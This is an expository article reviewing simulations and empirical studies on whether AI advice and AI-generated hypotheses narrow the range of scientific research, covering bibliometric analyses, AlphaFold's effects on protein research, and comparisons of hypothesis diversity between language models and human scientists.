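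Uniform AI advice can do more harm in communities with more expertise. Fazelpour and colleagues compared teams that could explore only five of the 20 decisions by themselves with teams that could explore 15. In the first tenth of the rounds, uniform advice helped both kinds of community, with gains of more than 20% for fully separable problems in the earlier PhilArchive version of the paper. By the end, the communities with little expertise kept a small advantage, but those with more expertise often did worse than they would have without AI. Their teams could have found good computational choices themselves, by varied routes, and the AI had replaced some of that searching. A real trial of an AI tool that ended after the first few months could record the early gain and miss the later loss.

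Scientists partly control whether a problem separates. Shared protocols, standard data formats and an agreed division of labour make it easier to reuse one team's computational methods elsewhere. A field that has these can use uniform advice more safely than one in which every analysis depends on local details.

### Random advice and tailored advice

One proposed remedy is to vary the AI's answers. Fazelpour and colleagues tested an AI that picks a team at random from the top tenth of the community and passes on that team's computational decisions. Another AI tailors its advice by looking at all 20 of a team's current decisions and naming the one computational decision whose reversal would raise that team's score the most.

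Random advice helped only where uniform advice did. On separable problems, it kept teams from all copying the same leader, so the benefits lasted even when teams asked often. On non-separable problems, it did no better than uniform advice and could still do harm. Teams received different recommendations, but each came from a team in other circumstances, and most still didn't fit. For example, the team that works with animals gains nothing if the AI offers it one of ten models trained on cells instead of always the same one.

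Tailored advice helped substantially where uniform advice had failed. Teams rejected less of it, so they wasted fewer rounds. It also sent them in different directions, because they had started from different positions. At low rates of use, transient diversity was level with or slightly higher than in communities without AI.

The two kinds of AI also differ in ways other than fit. The uniform AI replaces all ten of a team's computational decisions with those of an existing team, while the tailored AI changes only one decision and can suggest something that no team is doing. To find out which difference mattered, Fazelpour and colleagues built another AI that also copies ten decisions from an existing team, but chooses the team whose decisions would work best for the team asking. It did much better than the uniform AI, so fit accounts for much of the gain.

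Tailored advice was slightly worse than random advice when the problem split completely into two halves. Fazelpour and colleagues suggest that an AI that always recommends the best next step leads teams to the nearest local optimum, and that teams spent too much effort on the half the AI already covered. An AI that could change two decisions at once did better. Both versions helped more when most of the teams' own expertise lay in the half the AI didn't cover.

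Too much tailored advice can also do harm. In an earlier model, from *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025), an AI advised teams on only four of 20 decisions. The tailored version tried all 16 combinations of the four and recommended the best one for the team that asked. Teams asked the AI instead of copying one another in one set of runs, and instead of exploring in another.

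| How often teams asked | Asking replaced copying | Asking replaced exploring |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | Tailored advice for everyone did best | Tailored advice for everyone did best, slightly ahead of the mixed community |
| 75% of the time | The mixed community did best | The mixed community and the community without AI both beat tailored advice for everyone |

In the mixed community, only half the teams had access to the tailored AI. O'Brien and colleagues think this community did well because the teams with AI made large early gains, which spread to the others, while the teams without it kept exploring after the advice had stopped helping. In the laboratory example too, the best joint result came when only one of the two laboratories used the AI.

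The two simulations probably produced different results partly because the AI's scope differs. In the earlier simulation, once a team has the best of 16 combinations, asking again is useless until one of its other decisions changes. In the later one, the AI improves one of ten decisions at a time, so it takes longer to run out of useful suggestions. The difficulty of the problem also matters. O'Brien and colleagues used a K of 5 for their main results, but frequent use of tailored advice became beneficial when they raised K to 10.

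### Which assumptions carry the results

The teams in both simulations know at once whether a change would improve their strategy, so bad advice wastes only one round. Real researchers often ask an AI about questions they can't judge for themselves, and they may follow a mistaken suggestion for years. Fazelpour and colleagues expect unsuitable advice to do far more harm in practice than in their model.

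The same idealization makes tailored advice look better than it would be. The simulated AI knows a team's whole strategy and what each possible change would achieve. A real AI couldn't know all this, because much of what a laboratory does is never written down and nobody knows the result of an experiment before running it. When the simulated AI sometimes suggested a random change instead of the best one, it did slightly worse but the overall pattern stayed the same. That test doesn't cover an AI that makes the same mistake for every team. The simulation also leaves out the danger that tailored advice may confirm what people already believe.

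Uniform advice may look worse than it should because the AI in this model can only repeat what the leading team already does. A real language model can offer ideas of its own and draw on other fields, but if it gives every laboratory the same new idea, the lack of variety remains. Consulting several language models might not help much. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), asking ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses only from 2.9 to 3.6 for a set of materials-science papers.

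The simulations also leave out competition. A simulated team gets the full value of its strategy even if 99 others have the same one, whereas Kitcher's prize-seeking chemists had a reason to leave a crowded method. Rewards for being first might push real laboratories away from the AI's most obvious suggestion, or towards it if it offers the fastest route to a publishable result.

Finally, the simulated teams never learn whether the AI's suggestions are useful. They consult it at a fixed rate, even in late rounds when its suggestions no longer help, and a good part of the harm comes from those wasted rounds. Real scientists might notice this and look for ideas elsewhere.

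### When people can seek out rare knowledge

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the two tails. In each round, 25 people each choose whether to pay for a sample from the whole curve, buy a cheaper AI sample that comes only from the middle, or do nothing. In the standard version, the AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is almost half of the curve. The 100 most recent samples, from either source, make up the public's picture of the truth.

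People earn more when their sample brings the public picture closer to the truth, and everyone can see which kind of sample paid off in earlier rounds. If too many people rely on the AI, they neglect the tails, and a sample from the whole curve becomes more valuable, so some people should be willing to pay the higher price for one. Peterson wanted to know whether this incentive would be enough to preserve rare knowledge.

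It was only partly enough. Peterson measured the gap between the public picture and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The final gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price.

The gap was smaller when people learned the value of each source faster, and fast learning could offset a larger discount. Learning that fast is hard in science, where the value of a neglected line of research may take decades to show. Du Toit's work on continental drift, for example, would have looked unpromising for years.

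Two other assumptions strongly affect Peterson's results. If the AI leaves out only what lies more than two standard deviations from the average, it does very little damage, so the outcome depends on how much rare material real systems omit. Peterson also assumes that a new generation arrives every ten rounds and takes existing public knowledge for the full range, after which the AI's samples narrow too. Without new generations, the public loses some rare knowledge, but the loss doesn't keep growing. The continuing collapse described in the paper's title therefore requires people, or AI systems that learn from other AI systems' output, to treat what remains as the full range of knowledge.

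In Peterson's model, AI makes some knowledge easier to get but doesn't affect people's ability to produce the rest. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes a model in which AI does affect that ability. When people work on a problem of their own, they also add a little to what everyone knows, as a doctor does by working through a difficult diagnosis. An AI agent that gives them good advice about their particular case gives them less reason to do that work, so shared knowledge grows more slowly or shrinks. This is the kind of tailored advice that did so well in Fazelpour and colleagues' simulation, where the AI's accuracy never depended on what the teams had learned.

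*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that shared knowledge collapses only if people greatly reduce their own efforts when the AI improves. A collapse is unlikely where professional standards, curiosity or institutional duties keep people working on problems themselves.

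## Has the published record already narrowed?

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers often develop AI methods rather than apply them. AI seemed to help the careers of the scientists who used it, but their papers together covered a narrower range of topics than other papers.

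### How AI-assisted papers compare with the rest

Hao and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to identify AI-assisted papers from their titles and abstracts. Experts then labelled a sample from each discipline without seeing the model's classifications. Against their labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI-assisted papers that the model flagged. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

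Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a second model to turn each paper's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from a discipline, found the average position c of each group, and measured the distance from c to the farthest paper in the group:

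KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i, and KE stands for "knowledge extent". Over 1,000 such draws, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Because a single unusual paper determines a group's extent, a second measure, entropy, is useful. It was also lower for the AI papers, which means they clustered more heavily on some problems.

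Hao and colleagues also measured engagement, which is how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. If ten papers cite an original, they form 45 pairs, and citations within nine of those pairs would give an engagement of 20%. Engagement was 22% lower around AI papers, which would reduce the nine pairs to seven. Hao and colleagues conclude that researchers crowd around popular AI results without forming a connected new field, and that more of their work overlaps.

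Low engagement could also mean that an AI paper introduced a useful tool. Geologists and cancer researchers who adopt the same image classifier have little reason to cite each other. This explanation fits the finding that an AI paper and the papers citing it covered 3.46% more ground, on average, than their non-AI equivalents.

The evidence of overlap is also weaker than it looks. Hao and colleagues found that, among papers citing the same work, the closest pair in which neither paper cited the other was 76.51% closer than the closest pair in which one did. But they compared about 539 million unlinked pairs with 52 million linked ones, and the smallest distance tends to be smaller in a larger set anyway.

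Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards problems with plentiful data. They found that popularity, earlier impact and funding priority explained almost nothing about why some topics attract more AI than others, while the amount of available data seemed to matter a great deal. They worry that scientists will neglect questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are necessarily scarce.

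### What a 4.63% gap can show

According to the paper's abstract, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". The figure compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, rather than measuring a change in science over time. A random sample of 1,000 papers from the whole dataset would contain only seven or eight that used AI, so even a very narrow group of AI papers could hardly affect the sample's range of topics.

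Whether AI narrows a field depends on what its users would have studied otherwise. Suppose researchers in a field publish 900 papers a year on 100 topics, and AI lets them publish another 100 papers on ten of those topics. The AI papers cover fewer topics than the rest, but the field still covers all 100. If the 100 AI papers had instead replaced the only work on 20 rare topics, the field would have shrunk to 80 topics. Hao and colleagues' comparison would show a gap between AI papers and the rest in both cases.

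AI's share of papers has grown, so displacement is more plausible now than the overall 0.75% suggests. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) estimates that in 2024 AI featured in 10.7% of physical science and engineering papers that reported a method, and in 4.4% of such papers in the life sciences. The 10.7% figure includes computer science.

The 4.63% is also hard to interpret because it is a difference in distance, not in the number of topics. A circle with a 4.63% shorter radius has 9% less area, and in more dimensions the loss of volume is larger. Papers that cite the same work but not each other are typically 18.11% farther apart than papers that do cite each other. The gap between AI papers and the rest is about a quarter of that, but the comparison is rough because the 18.11% describes pairs of papers and the 4.63% describes the edges of whole groups.

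Some gap would probably appear for any group of papers that share a method. BERT identified AI papers from their titles and abstracts, and the embeddings came from the same text. Papers that all mention neural networks should therefore lie somewhat closer together, whatever their subject. Comparing AI papers with papers that share another technique, such as mass spectrometry, would show how much of the gap is specific to AI.

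Castro-Torres and colleagues found a similar concentration without embeddings. They used a language model to identify the methods in more than 227 million abstracts, separating papers that used AI from those that only mentioned it. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher for AI-based work than for other work. They think scientists have so far applied AI to the few topics where it fits easily. If so, the concentration could fade as AI spreads to other topics.

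People who adopt AI may also have differed from their colleagues beforehand. A geneticist with a million DNA sequences has more reason to use machine learning than a palaeontologist with three fossils, and both may have chosen their subjects long before AI was an option. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and found that AI users still had more papers and citations, but the comparison doesn't show which topics those users would have chosen without AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

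Most of these papers also did not use AI to choose experiments. The most common methods included support vector machines and principal component analysis, which sort or simplify data that people have already collected. Hao and colleagues find the same pattern in the era of generative AI, which they date from 2023, but they call that part of their analysis preliminary.

A narrow group of papers can still contain unusual ones. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) compared AI and non-AI papers in a sample of more than a million. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, a score that combined novelty with later citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining existing knowledge in new ways, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem were better at introducing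 new concepts.

Part of that novelty may come from adding AI to a subject. Almost 75% of the AI-based works in Castro-Torres and colleagues' data cite computer science, compared with under 30% of other works. A soil scientist who applies a neural network makes an unusual combination, but if a hundred soil scientists do the same, their papers may all look novel compared with the older literature and still be very similar to one another.

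### Topics before and after language models

To find out whether a whole field has narrowed, researchers have to follow all its papers over time. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, did this with the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They cite Hao and colleagues' concerns but find little sign of them at the level of whole disciplines.

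For each year, Bekkerman and colleagues sampled 100,000 pairs of papers and compared how often the two papers in each pair used various technical terms. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. The average distance barely changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell at a nearly steady rate from 2015, then slightly more slowly after 2021. They attribute this fall, which began well before researchers could ask a chatbot what to study, to researchers concentrating on deep learning and generative AI.

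In the health and life sciences, measured diversity fell much faster after 2022, as critics of AI had feared. But many of the terms the papers shared came from licensing notices, disclosures and statements of each author's contribution, which journals had been standardizing. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such terms, most of the decline disappeared. They think the rest comes from standard text they missed, although a small real decline is also possible.

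Average distance changes little when a field loses its rare topics. Suppose that 50 common topics share 95% of a field's papers equally and 50 rare topics share the other 5%. If the distance between two papers is 0 when they are on the same topic and 1 when they are not, the average is 0.982. If every rare topic disappeared and its papers moved to the common ones, the average would fall only to 0.980. The samples were large enough to detect a change of that size, but the line on a graph could look nearly flat even though half the topics had gone.

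Language models had certainly affected the wording of these papers by 2025. Of 14,484 common English words, 796 became markedly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore" and "establish". So far, the models' effect on how scientists write is clearer than their effect on what scientists write about. Papers appear long after researchers choose their questions, so data ending in 2025 capture little of the influence of AI agents that propose hypotheses.

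### What happened after AlphaFold

A sudden change in one field can be better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between people who chose to use AI and people who didn't. In 2021, Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by its program AlphaFold2, and by 2022 its database held more than 200 million. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold2 changes which experiments look worthwhile, though it doesn't choose them. Every laboratory got the same predictions, so the release shows what can happen when a whole field relies on one system.

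Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that research broadened. They studied 570,000 proteins, of which only 8% had an experimental structure. The predicted structures added little for those proteins but a great deal for the rest. After the predictions were released, basic research on proteins without an experimental structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that had one. Early drug research showed no such shift, although the data were noisy. Hill and Stein suggest that scientists need to learn more about the proteins without experimental structures before they can use them as drug targets.

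Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found narrowing in the same field. They counted experimentally solved structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and compared proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well with those it predicts poorly. For a protein with confident predictions along its whole length, deposits rose by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and newly solved proteins tended to be closer relatives of known ones. Structures with new folds became less common. Mohnen and Gans warn that future AI systems, which will learn from this archive, may have more data but not a broader range of it.

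Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, used the same archive and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They grouped similar proteins and calculated how much of each project's work went to groups that nobody had studied before. This share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if the earlier decline had continued. The change was concentrated in proteins with high-confidence predictions and in papers that cited AlphaFold. Those papers covered 38.3% more new proteins than other papers from the same period.

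Hill and Stein's result is compatible with Mohnen and Gans's, because a biologist can use a predicted structure to study an unfamiliar protein's role in disease without solving the structure by experiment. The two studies of the archive are harder to reconcile. Sun and colleagues count the end of a decline as broadening, but a falling share has to level off eventually, so it might have done so without AlphaFold2. Mohnen and Gans mainly compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, so they could miss a change that affected both. They also measure how far a new protein is from known ones, while Sun and colleagues ask whether its group is new. A laboratory that works on a new group close to a familiar one adds to Sun and colleagues' count of novel work while staying close to existing knowledge.

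Sun and colleagues propose that a tool's effect depends on where it helps most. If z is a project's distance from existing knowledge, and h(z) is the project's chance of success as researchers see it, the gain from a tool is

r(z) = h_after(z) / h_before(z)

Suppose a tool raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% for a familiar protein and from 10% to 30% for an unfamiliar one. The chance rises by a fifth for the familiar protein but triples for the unfamiliar one, so the tool makes unfamiliar work relatively more attractive. Sun and colleagues call such a tool "frontier-expanding". They call a tool "data-reinforcing" if its gains are greatest near existing knowledge. Their example is an older technique that needs the structure of a closely related protein as a template. The data analysis tools in Hao and colleagues' study may often be data-reinforcing, since they work best where data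 are already plentiful.

How capable the AI is may matter too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things scientists already know. In both models, weak or moderate AI makes familiar work easier and so encourages small advances, while sufficiently capable AI leads scientists to attempt more novel research. Older AI methods could then have had a narrowing effect that newer ones don't share.

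### How narrow was research before AI?

Human researchers don't explore evenly either. The share of work on new kinds of protein was already falling before AlphaFold2, and computer science research was already converging before language models. An AI that explores narrowly may therefore do no worse than the scientists it advises.

Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, studied how biomedical scientists choose problems, using millions of articles published over 30 years. They represented knowledge as a network of molecules, with a link for each published relationship between two molecules. A molecule with many links counts as important, and a new link is riskier if it joins molecules that are far apart in the network. Scientists mostly added links around molecules that were already important, and their choices became more conservative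 over time.

Rzhetsky and colleagues then simulated other strategies. The scientists' usual strategy worked well when little of the network was known, but in mature fields, taking more risks and publishing failed experiments would have uncovered the network faster. A cautious strategy suits a career that depends on steady publications, even if it slows discovery for everyone. Jon Lorsch, who directed a US funding institute for medical research, told Nautilus that tight budgets make researchers and grant reviewers more conservative.

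Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, told Inside Science that the analysis was impressive but questioned its explanation. The study is observational, so it can't establish that incentives rather than good judgement made scientists cautious. They may have avoided distant combinations because they had reasons, not recorded in the network, to think those would fail.

Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, tested that possibility by running experiments chemists usually avoid. They studied crystals of metal oxides that form around amines, a family of nitrogen-containing molecules. A database of 5,010 such crystals contained 415 different amines, but 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the crystals. Reaction conditions were also uneven. In three years of laboratory records covering 557 related reactions,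 students had worked almost entirely at pH 8, following an earlier publication.

Jia and colleagues tested whether the popular amines were popular because they worked better, and found no sign that they did. They chose 27 popular amines and 28 that were unpopular or missing from the database, all easy to buy and with no significant difference in cost. They ran 548 experiments, about ten for each amine, with randomly chosen acidity and quantities. At least one experiment produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

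Lee Cronin, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, told Chemistry World that the results were interesting but not that surprising. But habit doesn't always make people too conservative. According to Jia and colleagues, polyethylene glycol succeeds in crystallizing proteins 59% of the time, yet only 36% of entries in the Protein Data Bank list it as the method used. Here scientists seem to have tried too many alternatives.

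Chemists' habits also affect AI trained on their records. Jia and colleagues trained one set of models on reactions that people had chosen and another on random reactions, using the same 37 amines for both. They then tested the best model of each kind on 110 new reactions with 11 amines absent from both training sets. Seven of the 11 amines produced at least one good crystal.

| | Trained on chemists' choices | Trained on random choices |
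|---|---|---|
| Reactions used for training | 467 | 370 |
| Correct predictions | 69% | 79% |
| Successful reactions identified | 46% | 85% |
| Amines with an identified success | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The model trained on random reactions did better with about a fifth less data. The test favoured it somewhat, because the conditions in the 110 new reactions were also random. The choices weren't completely random, since Jia and colleagues excluded impossible conditions and tried values near the published ones most often. Their results also come from one kind of chemistry, in which success was fairly common. Random choice would be far less useful if only one experiment in a million worked.

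Jia and colleagues then ran another 100 reactions for which one model predicted success and the other failure. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other didn't. Of these predictions, the model trained on chemists' choices got 16 out of 20 right, and the model trained on random choices got 12 out of 20 right. For six other amines, only the model trained on random choices predicted successes that the other didn't, and at least one of these predictions was right for each amine.

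## Do different AI models propose the same hypotheses?

Published research can't yet show what happens when AI systems choose the questions. Researchers have instead given many models the same scientific material, asked each for new hypotheses, and compared the answers. Different models often propose similar hypotheses, and in most comparisons human scientists' hypotheses vary more. The main exception comes from reasoning models, which generate extended reasoning before they answer.

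The earliest warning was that a single model repeats its own ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model generate 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language research. Only about 200 per topic, or 5%, were distinct. Expert reviewers still rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, because they read the ideas one at a time and didn't see the repetition. A laboratory could avoid this problem by using several companies' models, provided the models proposed different ideas.

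### Asking twelve models instead of one

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Harshit Bisht and colleagues tested whether different AI models propose the same hypotheses. They ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI on 50 papers from a workshop on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. Each model did two tasks ten times for every paper. The first task, which has a correct answer, was to read a summary of the experiments and infer the hypothesis behind them. The second was to read the whole paper and propose a new hypothesis that went beyond it. The team compared the resulting 24,480 hypotheses by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

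| Hypotheses compared | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred, same paper, models from different companies | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| New, same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| New, same paper, two models from one company | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| New, same paper, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| New, different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

For the materials papers, switching to another company's model lowered the similarity of new hypotheses by 0.08. Switching to a different paper as well lowered it by another 0.25. The choice of paper therefore affected similarity much more than the choice of company.

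The Vendi score showed the same pattern. In sets of ten new hypotheses, replacing one model with ten raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses from 2.9 to 3.6 for the materials papers and from 2.6 to 3.1 for the biology papers. Ten hypotheses about ten different materials papers scored only 6.5, so 3.6 is not as low as it seems. Using ten models raised the score for every paper, by about a quarter on average in materials science and a fifth in biology.

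Bisht and colleagues didn't ask any people to do the same tasks. Ten scientists who had all just read one paper might also propose similar ways to extend it, especially when asked, as the models were, for a hypothesis based on a gap or open question in the paper. If a paper ends by naming an obvious next experiment, agreement on that experiment may only show that the models repeated the paper's suggestion. The models also answered independently, whereas one model asked for ten different hypotheses in a single reply could avoid repeating its earlier suggestions.

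### Starting from the same five papers

Tang and Yang did compare AI ideas with human work, on a much larger scale. They gave AI research agents the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked for a new research idea. They ran five language models in each of five set-ups, or frameworks. In the simplest, the model answered once. In the other four, the model could search for more literature, and it either criticized its own idea, worked in stages, discussed the idea with another agent, or held a tournament between rival hypotheses. The agents produced 219,655 usable ideas in 155 research areas, from cryo-electron microscopy to offshore wind power.

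| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the field's most frequent keywords in the next year | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The human papers are a sample of the starting papers for the breadth measure, and later papers that cite at least one of the five for the other measures.

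Switching to another model or framework again made little difference. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, and ideas from two different frameworks were 0.572 apart, both less than the distance between human papers. In one example, the five frameworks used the same language model and started from the same five papers on machine learning for networks, including one about random walks and one about a method based on polynomials. They proposed "PolyWalker", "GraphMamba", "PolyWalk-LR", "PolyDiff-GNN" and "AdaptiveWalk-GNN". Four of the five proposals used random walks, and four used polynomials. Across the study, 90.4% of ideas introduced a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% introduced a new research question.

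Telling agents to be original didn't stop them from proposing similar ideas. In one framework, Agent Laboratory, agents were told to propose an idea "unlike anything seen before". Their ideas were the furthest from the starting papers, with an average distance of 0.382, close to the human figure. But they were also more similar to one another than those of any other framework, with a breadth of 0.541.

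Mathematics was the exception. In that field, AI ideas were slightly more spread out than human papers and had nearly the same citation score, but neither difference was statistically significant. The AI ideas were still closer to their starting papers and covered fewer of the next year's frequent keywords.

It is hard to say how much of the gap in the other fields comes from AI, because AI and humans did different tasks, in ways that make human work look broader. An idea that combines five papers will tend to lie between them, so a collection of such ideas would be less spread out than the original papers even if people had written all of those ideas. A later human paper counts as a follow-on if it cites just one of the five, perhaps only for a measurement technique, so it may be about something else.

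The human papers had also gone through years of work and peer review, while the AI ideas were untested proposals. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Researchers often change their plans as results come in, so a finished paper ends up further from its starting point than the original idea was. But reviewers may have rejected the strangest human ideas, so that the published papers understate the range of ideas people have.

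The embeddings also add some uncertainty, because two ideas can share most of their vocabulary but differ in mechanism, or describe the same mechanism in different fields' terms. Tang and Yang first had a language model reduce every idea and paper to its research question and methods, which removes differences in format but not this problem. The results don't depend entirely on average pairwise distance, though, since AI ideas were also closer than human papers to the centre of their research area (0.340 against 0.362).

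Nearly all the ideas came from small models. Four of the five models had between 8 and 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, accounted for only 2,400 of 232,800 runs. Its ideas had the lowest breadth score of the five, 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers, but their citation score was as good as that of the human papers.

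That score deserves the least weight of the four measures. An AI idea has no citations, so Tang and Yang gave it the average score of the 20 human papers closest to it. When they tested this method on human papers, the average had a correlation of only 0.155 with a paper's own citations, and so explained about 2% of the variation. The method would also give a low score to a new idea in an unpopular area, even if that idea later made the area popular.

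### When people and models do the same task

A fairer comparison gives people and AI models the same problem and collects their answers before journals filter them. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, with 13 professors, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models. The task was to predict which academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality. Participants had a list of 13 features, such as a paper's discipline and the estimated share of women among its authors, and picked the five they thought most informative. They said whether each of the five made such a discussion more or less likely. They also picked three pairs of features they expected to matter in combination, and wrote a theory to explain their choices.

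The correct answers came from a statistical analysis of about 80,000 papers for race and 95,000 for gender. For single features, a participant's score is the number of correct features chosen with the right direction minus the number chosen with the wrong direction, all divided by five. Someone who got three right and missed the other two would score 0.6. Li and colleagues also scored each group's pooled prediction, which averages its members' choices.

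| Prediction | Average person | Average model | All people pooled | All models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Gender, pairs of features | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

On single features for race, individual people and models scored equally well, but pooling added 0.17 to the human score and only 0.06 to the models'. Pooling works by letting different mistakes cancel out, and the models tended to make the same ones. The human advantage remained when the researchers compared groups of equal size. However, the models' pooled score was higher for pairs of features on race, though that difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the humans' lead on single features for gender.

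People and models differed even more in their written theories. Human theories were on average about 2.2 times as far apart as AI theories. In every condition, a clustering program placed at least 92% of the AI theories in a single dense group, but never more than 32% of the human ones. After seeing the correct answers, the models rewrote their theories more thoroughly than people did, yet the new versions were as similar to one another as the old ones had been.

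The AI theories may look more alike partly because they were two to three times as long as the human ones, and long texts that each touch on most of the relevant themes can have similar embeddings even when their main arguments differ. The predictions were choices from a list, so measuring their diversity required no embeddings. Human predictions were still 86% more diverse on average, so the difference is real for this task, though perhaps smaller than the texts suggest. The study covered a single subject in social science, where people from different disciplines have many competing theories to draw on.

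Judges who didn't know who had written the theories preferred the AI ones. They rated theories with more causal steps higher, although the extra steps didn't make predictions more accurate. A funding agency that assessed such theories one at a time might therefore choose mostly AI proposals and lose variety without noticing. Similarly, the two laboratories in the earlier example did worse together because both chose the better adviser.

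### Do reasoning models close the gap?

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that some models propose hypotheses as varied as people's. They took 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and extracted each one's research question and background, but not its hypotheses. They then had 26 models answer each question with as many hypotheses as the preprint had stated.

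The 19 models without a reasoning stage gave similar hypotheses for the same paper. Hypotheses from the seven reasoning models were more diverse, and their diversity didn't differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses. The difference between the two kinds of model also appeared with another embedding model and with journal articles from 2026, which the models were very unlikely to have seen in training. The similarity of hypotheses therefore depends on the model, and findings from small or older models may not apply to newer ones.

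However, the comparison with people measured how widely each source's hypotheses ranged across many papers, relative to the question in each paper. A model could match human authors on this measure and still give the same answer as every other model to any particular question. This may be why the result seems to conflict with that of Bisht and colleagues, whose 12 models, including the reasoning model GPT-5, agreed closely on individual papers. Another possible reason is that many of their models ran with little reasoning. The comparison with people also had only one set of authors for each paper, so it doesn't show how much ten human teams would have differed on the same question.

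Bao and colleagues found another kind of narrowness in every model they tested, involving null hypotheses. These are predictions, which scientists sometimes make, that an expected effect doesn't exist. One example concerned how the mix of political views in people's social media feeds over about six months affects their feelings towards the opposing party. The human hypothesis was that the mix makes no difference, because hostility between parties rests on stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing views would reduce hostility, and the reasoning model o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan people already were.

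Human authors hypothesized that there was no effect in 0.8% of papers, while nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did. Embedding distance would probably miss this difference, because "A affects B" and "A does not affect B" are almost the same sentence. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, since the authors may have had preliminary results or years of experience that suggested there was no effect. Giving the models the papers' introductions, or letting them search the web, didn't close the gap.

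### Which proposals do scientists take up?

People can narrow a varied set of proposals when they choose from it. Bao and colleagues sent each scientist five AI-generated hypotheses about the question in that scientist's own paper, and 5,259 scientists returned usable ratings. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. An increase of 0.2 in cosine similarity raised their willingness by about a quarter of a point, even between hypotheses they had rated as equally novel, feasible and likely to be true. A hypothesis's chance of being true also affected their willingness about two and a half times as much as its novelty did.

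The scientists were stating intentions and knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so their real choices could differ. Hao and colleagues' comparison of published papers suggests that AI-assisted research might contract. The preference for familiar ideas could still explain how this would happen, even if the models become as varied as people.

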